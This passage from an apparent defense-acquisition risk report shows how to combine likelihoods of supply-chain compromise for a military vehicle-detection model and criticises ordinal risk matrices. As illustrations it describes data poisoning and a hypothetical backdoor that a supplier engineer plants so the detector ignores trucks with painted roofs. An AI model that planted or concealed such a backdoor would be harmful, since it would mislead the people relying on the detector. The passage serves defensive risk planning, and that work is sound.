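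The objection to assumed compromise is that if every stage is suspect, a program has no reason to start with one rather than another. DoD's argument had a similar weakness, since the danger of a black box applied equally to the companies the department wanted to use instead. That left DoD's distrust of Anthropic, which is a vetting judgment.

A program can still rank the stages by how much damage each could do and how easily it can limit that damage. For the running example, the ranking might look like this.

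| If an adversary controlled | Worst result | What would limit it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update server | Every fielded detector changes at once | Comparing the models on fielded computers with the approved list | Small |
| Labels for one class | The detector misreads one type of truck | A test set that outsiders label | About 3% more labels |
| Training servers | One release contains false labels or a backdoor | Repeating the training on an isolated computer | Double the computing for that release |
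| Pretrained model | The detector misses any vehicle with the trigger | A second detector built on another supplier's model | About double the computing |

The update server comes first because compromising it would do the widest damage and checking it costs almost nothing. The test set comes next because checking it is cheap and also catches honest mistakes. A program with a small budget might stop there and have an analyst confirm every detection before anyone fires on it. The analyst would catch a truck mislabeled as a bus if the image is clear, but would never see a vehicle that the detector missed.

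Even this ranking depends on some trust. The second detector limits the damage only if the same adversary does not control both models, and the program office can judge that only by asking who made each model and what they built it on. If the prime contractor runs the comparison of fielded models, an intruder on its network could falsify the result. The program office should run that comparison itself, because it is inexpensive and the other safeguards are of little use if an adversary can replace the detector after testing.

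## Combining likelihoods from parties who each see one part

Ranking the stages by possible damage helps the program office decide which safeguards to buy first. The office also needs to know how likely an adversary is to get in at one or more stages, and no single company can estimate that because each sees mainly its own stage. Suppose the parties in the running example have estimated these likelihoods for each stage over the whole contract.

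| Stage | Party best placed to estimate it | Stage likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Government-furnished imagery | Program office | 2% |
| Labeling | Labeling subcontractor | 5% |
| Pretrained model | Commercial supplier | 3% |
| Training | Prime contractor | 1% |
| Updates | Prime contractor | 4% |

### From five estimates to one

To find the chance of at least one compromise, work out the chance that every stage stays sound and subtract it from 1. If the stages are independent, meaning that a compromise at one makes a compromise at another neither more nor less likely, the chances of staying sound multiply:

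program likelihood = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

With the five values in the table this gives

1 − 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.96 ≈ 14.2%

That is nearly three times the figure for labeling, which is the highest of the five. It is the chance that an adversary gets far enough into at least one stage to change what that stage delivers. The chance that the detector misreads trucks as a result is lower, because some intruders only steal data and some tampering fails.

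The formula works only if every party has estimated the likelihood of the same kind of event over the same period. The Department of Defense's *Risk, Issue, and Opportunity (RIO) Management Guide for Defense Acquisition Programs* (2023) ties each likelihood to a specific, well-defined event and suggests an "if–then" wording. For labeling, this might read, "If someone alters labels before delivery, then the detector will report trucks as buses." The period matters because if the subcontractor's 5% is an annual figure and the contract lasts three years, its stage likelihood over the full contract is about 14% (1 − 0.95³), and the program likelihood rises from 14.2% to 22.5%.

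Independence is also doubtful. A foreign intelligence service that wants to spoil the detector might attack several of the companies at once, and success at one could help it into the next. On the other hand, a service with a small budget might pick one company and leave the others alone. Without knowing which is closer to the truth, the program office can still set limits:

largest stage likelihood ≤ program likelihood ≤ sum of the stage likelihoods

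The program likelihood is at least 5%, because a compromise at the labeling firm is enough on its own. It is exactly 5% if the other four stages are compromised only when labeling is. It is at most 15%, because adding the five values counts every possible compromise at least once, and it is exactly 15% if no two stages are ever compromised together.

Bernard and Vanduffel (2015), in *A New Approach to Assessing Model Risk in High Dimensions*, describe the same difficulty in finance, where analysts often know how each risk behaves but not how the risks interact. They note that bounds are wide when they ignore all information about the interaction. Here the upper bound is three times the lower one. If the risks are independent, the combined likelihood is close to the upper bound, because unlikely events rarely coincide by chance. A program office that adds the five numbers will overstate that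 likelihood by less than a percentage point.

A program likelihood near 5% would be less reassuring than it looks, because each incident would compromise more stages. The average number of compromised stages is 0.15 whether or not the stages are independent, since averages add either way. If the program likelihood is 15%, each incident involves one stage, but if it is 5%, each involves three on average, and the program could lose its labels, pretrained model and update server together.

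### Why separate scores mislead

Programs do not all grade likelihood on the same scale. DoD's acquisition risk guide and MITRE's *Risk Management Toolkit*, which also serves acquisition programs, both have five levels, but with different limits.

| Level | DoD | MITRE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not likely, over 1% to 20% | Very unlikely, 0% to 10% |
| 2 | Low likelihood, over 20% to 40% | Unlikely, 11% to 40% |
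| 3 | Likely, over 40% to 60% | About half of the time, 41% to 60% |
| 4 | Highly likely, over 60% to 80% | Likely, 61% to 90% |
| 5 | Near certainty, over 80% to 99% | Very likely, 91% to 100% |

Suppose each of the five stages has a likelihood of 15%. Each party would correctly report level 1 on DoD's scale, "not likely". If the stages are independent, the program likelihood is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%, which is level 3, "likely". A program manager reading five reports of "not likely" would have no reason to expect that.

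The program manager also could not work out the 56% from the grades. If all five stages are at level 1, the program likelihood could be anywhere from about 5% (every stage just above 1%) to 67% (every stage at 20%). On MITRE's scale, a stage at 15% falls in the second level instead of the lowest, so two contractors with the same risk could report different grades if they used different scales.

DoD's bands seem less suited to sabotage than to delays and cost overruns, which are often more likely than not. In the running example, four of the five stages are at level 1, the prime contractor's 1% falls just below the bottom of the scale, and the program likelihood of 14.2% is also at level 1. DoD allows programs to use wider or narrower percentage ranges, so the program office could define bands such as 1% to 3% and 3% to 10% for security risks. That would separate the stages better, but the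 office would still need the percentages to combine the stages' likelihoods.

### Why scores cannot be added or multiplied

The levels form an ordinal scale, so their numbers show only order. A runner who finishes second does not necessarily take twice as long as the winner. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, uses the psychologist Stanley Stevens's classification of scales to explain which operations are valid. An ordinal scale supports comparisons such as "higher than". Adding requires equal steps between the numbers, as in degrees of temperature, and multiplying also requires a true zero, as in weights or probabilities. Krisper points out that people readily multiply the numbers that stand for "high risk" and "moderate impact", although nobody would multiply the words.

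The results depend on how the levels are numbered. Suppose the program office rates malicious labels at likelihood 1 and consequence 5, and late delivery of labels at likelihood 2 and consequence 3. Multiplying gives 5 for malicious labels and 6 for late ones, so lateness looks worse. If the office instead numbered the five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which Krisper lists among the spacings in use, the same ratings would give 16 for malicious labels and 8 for late ones, reversing the ranking. The Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) reports the same flaw in a summary of a study of risk matrices, the grids that turn a likelihood grade and a consequence grade into a priority.

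People in many fields combine scores arithmetically to rate risk. The rating method of OWASP, a software security nonprofit, averages scores for the attacker and the weakness to get a likelihood, according to *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024). One AI provider's safety framework multiplies scores for likelihood, severity and observability into a number from 1 to 64. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework no credit for a precisely defined method because it was unclear how the provider arrived at the scores.

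The *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) multiplies three ratings to compare risks in radiation treatment, but it also gives reasons to doubt this method. Statements such as "twice the risk" have no formal validity, and neither does averaging the scores of several raters. A higher product does not reliably mean a higher risk, particularly when an event is severe but rare, as data or model poisoning usually is.

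Grades can misrank risks even when nobody multiplies them. Krisper repeats an example built on an older US military safety standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The first loses 52.5 pounds a week, but the matrix rates it below the second because each spill is small. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When the most likely events do the least harm, the matrices can be worse than choosing at random. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* adds that this pattern of likelihood and harm is common in assessments of terrorism. The late and malicious labels in the running example also follow it.

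The Department of Defense avoids the worst of these errors. Its guide uses a matrix to combine each pair of grades instead of multiplying them, and warns against scores such as 2.4, which suggest more precision than the assessment has. When DoD multiplies, it uses real quantities, so a 40% chance of a $36 million loss counts as $14.4 million. A program can add these expected losses across stages even if the stages are not independent. DoD also tells programs to consider the cumulative effect of several risks, but the simulations it suggests are for cost and schedule.

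Grades are still useful within one company. The Department of the Navy's *Risk Management Guide* (2026) describes risk assessment as a qualitative process that relies on the commander's judgment, with numbers where relevant. But a company has to replace its grades with percentages or ranges before it sends its estimates to the program office.

### Attacks that need two stages

Assuming that compromises are independent is fairly cautious when estimating the chance of at least one, but it can dangerously understate the chance of an attack that needs two.

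Suppose an engineer at the model supplier plants a backdoor that makes the detector ignore trucks with a painted roof. Suppose also that fine-tuning on honest labels would erase the backdoor, but a labeler who leaves such trucks unmarked would preserve it. The attack requires compromising both the model (3% likely) and the labels (5% likely). If the two compromises are independent, the chance of both is 0.03 × 0.05, or 0.15%, and the program office would probably rank the attack near the bottom of its list. But if one intelligence service recruits both people, the chance could be as high as 3%, the smaller of the two likelihoods and 20 times the independent figure. Both results are consistent with the same two estimates.

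An analyst can narrow the gap by asking how likely a compromise of the model would be if the labeling firm had already been compromised. If the two compromises are independent, the answer is 3%. It can't be higher than 60%, because 60% of 5% is 3%, the model's overall likelihood of compromise. An estimate of 10% would put the likelihood of the two-stage attack at 0.5%. This question is easier to answer than one about joint probabilities because the analyst can check concrete facts, such as whether the two companies share an owner, a software vendor or staff.

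The same reasoning shows how much a safeguard is worth. Suppose the program adds a second detector built on another supplier's model, and each model has a 3% chance of containing a backdoor. If the suppliers have nothing in common, the chance that both models have one is 0.09%. If both suppliers started from the same public model, that chance could be close to 3%, and the second detector would add very little protection against a backdoor. An independent test set helps in a similar way. If one firm labels both the training data and the test data, and has a 5% chance of being compromised, a single compromise can spoil both sets. If a separate firm with the same 5% risk labels the test data, the chance that both sets are compromised falls to 0.25%, unless the two firms rent the same labeling platform.

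Some attacks that alter two files need only one compromise. The altered wrapper and settings file that Arif and colleagues tested work only together, but whoever republishes the package controls both. Multiplying a small probability for each file would therefore badly understate the likelihood of the attack.

Shared software can link stages that have no other connection. Smith and Ingram describe faults in the automated build system of TensorFlow, a popular library for building models, that would have let an attacker create malicious releases. Suppose the labeling platform, the model supplier and the prime contractor all use one such library, and there is a 1% chance of an adversary getting into all three through it. The stage likelihoods do not change, since they should already include this route.

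| | All stages independent | With the shared library |
|---|---|---|
| At least one stage compromised | 14.2% | 12.4% |
| Labels and pretrained model both compromised | 0.15% | 1.1% |

The program likelihood falls slightly, but the two-stage attack becomes about seven times as likely. A program office that tracked only the first row would miss this increase. All of the prime contractor's 1% now comes from the library, so more careful work by its own engineers would not reduce it unless they also changed how they use the library.

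### One supplier, many programs

A common-cause compromise can also affect several programs. Arif and colleagues cite the breach of SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, and the tampering with xz-utils, a data compression tool, to show how one altered component can affect thousands of systems. A compromised labeling firm or model supplier can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Smith and Ingram note that most organizations rely on public or commercial datasets because collecting and labeling their own is difficult and expensive, so different programs may easily use the same source.

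Suppose ten detector programs each estimate a 5% likelihood of a compromise at their labeling firm. The table compares ten separate firms, assumed independent, with one firm that serves all ten programs. An intruder at the shared firm is assumed to alter every program's labels.

| | Ten separate firms | One shared firm |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of programs affected | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At least one program affected | 40% | 5% |
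| Three or more affected | About 1% | 5% |
| All ten affected | About 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

Sharing one labeling firm makes failures rarer but much larger. If one detector were faulty, DoD could probably rely on other systems while it repaired the labels. Losing ten at once, perhaps at the start of a war, would leave it with no substitutes. An adversary would also prefer to strike all ten together, and could wait until that was most useful.

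Sharing a firm can be the right choice. A large firm can afford better security than ten small ones, and if that reduced its chance of compromise from 5% to 1%, the average number of affected programs would fall from 0.5 to 0.1. A 1% chance of losing all ten might still be worse than a larger chance of losing one, depending on how well DoD could cope. Someone other than the ten program managers has to make that comparison, because each manager's risk register lists the same 5% whether the firm has one customer or ten.

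DoD's guide has a chapter on risks that cross programs, but it mainly covers systems that have to work together, such as a helicopter and its missiles. Two detectors that share only a labeling firm have no interface to manage. The chapter also describes a useful tool, a memorandum of agreement with "tripwires" that require one program to warn others of a significant change in cost, schedule or performance. Programs that share a labeling firm could add a break-in at the firm as another tripwire.

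The guide also asks program executive officers, who oversee groups of programs, to consider risk across their whole portfolio. They are well placed to count how many programs use each supplier, although the Army and the Air Force could use the same labeling firm without either service's officers noticing. The count would be easy if every program provided an AI bill of materials that named its labeling firms.

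### Choosing which supplier to inspect

The percentages so far are single figures, but the parties are rarely that certain, so a range is more honest. The labeling subcontractor may have doubled its staff and may rent a platform it knows little about, so its 5% might be anything from 1% to 20%. The prime contractor keeps thorough training logs and can justify a range of 0.5% to 2%.

To see which uncertainty matters most, the program office can raise each stage's likelihood in turn from the bottom of its range to the top while keeping the others at their original values. The ranges are illustrative, and the calculation assumes independence.

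| Stage | Original value | Range | Program likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeling | 5% | 1% to 20% | 10.6% to 27.7% |
| Pretrained model | 3% | 1% to 10% | 12.4% to 20.4% |
| Updates | 4% | 2% to 6% | 12.4% to 16.0% |
| Government-furnished imagery | 2% | 1% to 5% | 13.3% to 16.8% |
| Training | 1% | 0.5% to 2% | 13.7% to 15.0% |

A one-point change in any stage's likelihood changes the program likelihood by about 0.9 points, since the other four stages are probably sound. The width of a stage's range therefore matters more than its original value. Labeling stands out because its range is 19 points wide. Updates have a higher original value than the pretrained model but a narrower range, so there is less left to learn about them.

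An inspection is worth paying for if its result could change a decision. Suppose the program office will add safeguards if the program likelihood exceeds 20%. A finding that the labeling firm's likelihood is above about 11.5% would alone put the program over that limit. The pretrained model's likelihood would do so only at the very top of its range. Inspecting the prime contractor's training logs would not change the decision as long as its likelihood stays within the range of 0.5% to 2%, so the office should inspect the labeling firm first.

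The office also has to consider how much an inspection could reveal. At the labeling firm, an inspector can learn in a few days how many people can change a saved label, whether former employees still have accounts and whether anyone reads the login records. Auditors can relabel samples from each class. If the results narrowed the firm's range to between 2% and 4%, the program likelihood would lie between 11.5% and 13.3%. The model supplier's range is the next widest, but an inspection might narrow it very little because customers normally can't see the training data and scanners miss some backdoors. The program may do better to spend the money for that stage on a second detector.

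Two other considerations can change the order. Updates may deserve attention despite their narrower range because they can do the widest damage. Inspecting a supplier that serves several programs is a better use of an inspector's time because each program can use the findings. Ten programs that use the same labeling firm could share the cost of one thorough inspection instead of paying for ten superficial ones, if the firm's contracts allow them to share the results.

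### Who should do the sum

The prime contractor would have a conflict of interest in combining the likelihoods, though it seems the obvious choice because it deals with the labeling firm, the model supplier and the program office. It would be assessing its own work at two stages, training and updates, and the work of suppliers it chose at two more. Its 1% estimate for training is the lowest figure in the running example. That may reflect good security, but the company also has an interest in the customer believing it.

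Each company has reasons to give a low likelihood, since a high one might bring an inspection, a demand for new safeguards or the loss of the next contract. The Department of Defense acknowledges that government and industry can rank risks differently because of their incentives, and that the contractor usually decides how to handle risks on a fixed-price contract. The company generally pays for extra safeguards on such a contract out of its own profit. The incentive to give a low likelihood is weaker when the government reimburses the company's costs, and the company might even overstate a risk to get paid for reducing it.

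Modest understatement by every party is hard to notice. If each party in the running example reported half its true likelihood, the program likelihood would appear to be 7.3% instead of 14.2%, and none of the five figures would look absurd. Penalizing bad forecasts afterward would not help much, because a labeling firm that claims 1% when it believes 5% will usually finish the contract without an incident, and some compromises are never discovered.

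A better approach is to ask companies for facts and have someone else estimate the probabilities. The labeling firm would report how many people hold administrator accounts, how many employees left in the past year, and when it last tested its backups. A false answer to one of these questions is easier to disprove than an optimistic probability, and riskier to give.

DoD could hold this discussion in the joint boards its guide already suggests for managing shared risks, which the government's and the contractor's program managers often lead together. The guide also calls for prime contractors to pass on relevant risks from their subcontractors, and for important subcontractors to use the same risk software when practical, with barriers to protect each company's secrets. In the running example, the labeling firm could enter its answers where the program office can read them and the model supplier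 can't. The model supplier would probably decline to take part because it sells a standard product to many customers.

The program office should do the final calculation. Lugo and Davis note that DoD policy makes program managers explicitly accountable for cybersecurity throughout an acquisition, so the office will have to answer for the result. But the office isn't neutral, because it supplies the imagery and wants its program to go ahead. It might honestly believe, because nobody has checked, that data from other government offices has only a 2% chance of being bad.

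A third party, such as a government laboratory, could challenge all five figures, including the office's own. It would be most useful if it worked for many programs, since it could then spot shared suppliers and compare what different firms say about similar work. But it would cost money, need clearances and hold a list of every program's weak points that adversaries would want. For a single small detector, an independent reviewer who spends a few days questioning the ranges may be enough.

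The Internet Security Alliance's *AI and Cybersecurity in the Defense Industrial Base* (2026), a paper based on a presentation by the security chief of the contractor Leidos, ranks eight areas of AI risk by likelihood and impact together. This industry view is useful, but the program office can't put it into the formula because the ranking doesn't give likelihood separately.

| Rank | Risk | Rating |
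|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI agents that use software tools | Critical |
| 2 | Unreliable answers and too much trust in them | Critical |
| 3 | Leaks of sensitive or classified data | Critical |
| 4 | Adversaries' own progress in AI | High |
| 5 | Adversarial manipulation and data poisoning | High |
| 6 | Dependence on third parties and the supply chain | High |
| 7 | Theft of models and intellectual property | High |
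| 8 | Regulation, export controls and liability | Moderate |

The ranking gives no percentages, so it doesn't show whether the fifth risk is nearly as likely as the first or only a hundredth as likely. It also separates poisoning from dependence on suppliers, but false labels from a subcontractor belong to both, so two separate "high" ratings might understate the danger they pose. Much of the paper concerns language models that take actions on their own, which a vehicle detector doesn't do, so a program office should not conclude that poisoning is only the fifth most important threat to its detector.

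Self-interest doesn't explain the whole list. An association focused on regulatory policy might have put regulation near the top, and it came last. But the alliance does ask for tax credits, loans and legal protection, and its paper records a concern that prime contractors cannot take over the security of thousands of suppliers. That concern is reasonable, but it is also a reason not to let prime contractors vouch for those suppliers' likelihood estimates without evidence. The alliance wants proof that security has improved, not just completed checklists.

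### Are the numbers only guesses?

The five likelihoods are guesses, so 14.2% is more precise than they justify. In *Whereof one cannot speak*, Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya call the lack of input data one of the major criticisms of probabilistic risk assessment. The criticism is especially strong here because there is no public count of how often defense datasets are poisoned.

Replacing percentages with grades doesn't answer the criticism, because a grade such as "not likely" still rests on a guess and makes that guess harder to examine. Krisper recommends that analysts estimate a plausible range for each factor and then use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws values from each range thousands of times and records the results. This keeps the uncertainty visible, but analysts must decide which values within each range are more likely. Ferson (1996), in *What Monte Carlo Methods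 Cannot Do*, warns that without considerable data, analysts have to substitute assumptions for evidence.

The labeling stage shows how much such an assumption can matter. If the analyst treats every value from 1% to 20% as equally likely, the average is 10.5%, about twice the original estimate of 5%. With the other stages unchanged, the program likelihood rises from 14.2% to 19.1%. This increase comes from assuming a flat distribution, since the analyst has learned nothing new about the labeling firm.

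Carrying the ends of each range through the formula is safer. If all five stages are at the bottom of their ranges, the program likelihood is 5.4%, and if all are at the top, it is 37%. Without the assumption of independence, the range widens to 2%–43%, from the largest of the low values to the sum of the high ones. If the program's limit is 20%, these ranges can't settle whether it needs more safeguards. They do show that the available evidence is too weak to settle the question, which isn't apparent from the 14.2% figure. If an inspection narrowed the labeling range to 2%–4%, the program range under independence would shrink from 5%–37% to 6%–24%.

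Incident reports could replace the guesses over time. Suppose DoD collected them and found that 2 of 40 comparable labeling firms had suffered a break-in during a contract of similar length. The estimate would be 5%, with a standard 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 17%. That range is hardly narrower than the one the program office started with, but it would be based on data. It would still leave out break-ins that firms did not notice or report.

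The hardest objection is that adversaries, unlike storms and worn-out parts, respond to defenses. If the program cut the likelihood at the labeling firm from 5% to 1%, the calculated program likelihood would fall from 14.2% to 10.6%. But an adversary who finds the labeling firm well guarded may turn to the model supplier instead, which would raise that stage's likelihood above 3% and make the real improvement smaller than the calculated one. The program office should therefore reconsider all five estimates whenever it strengthens one stage, starting with the stages that an adversary could reach most easily with the same people and skills.
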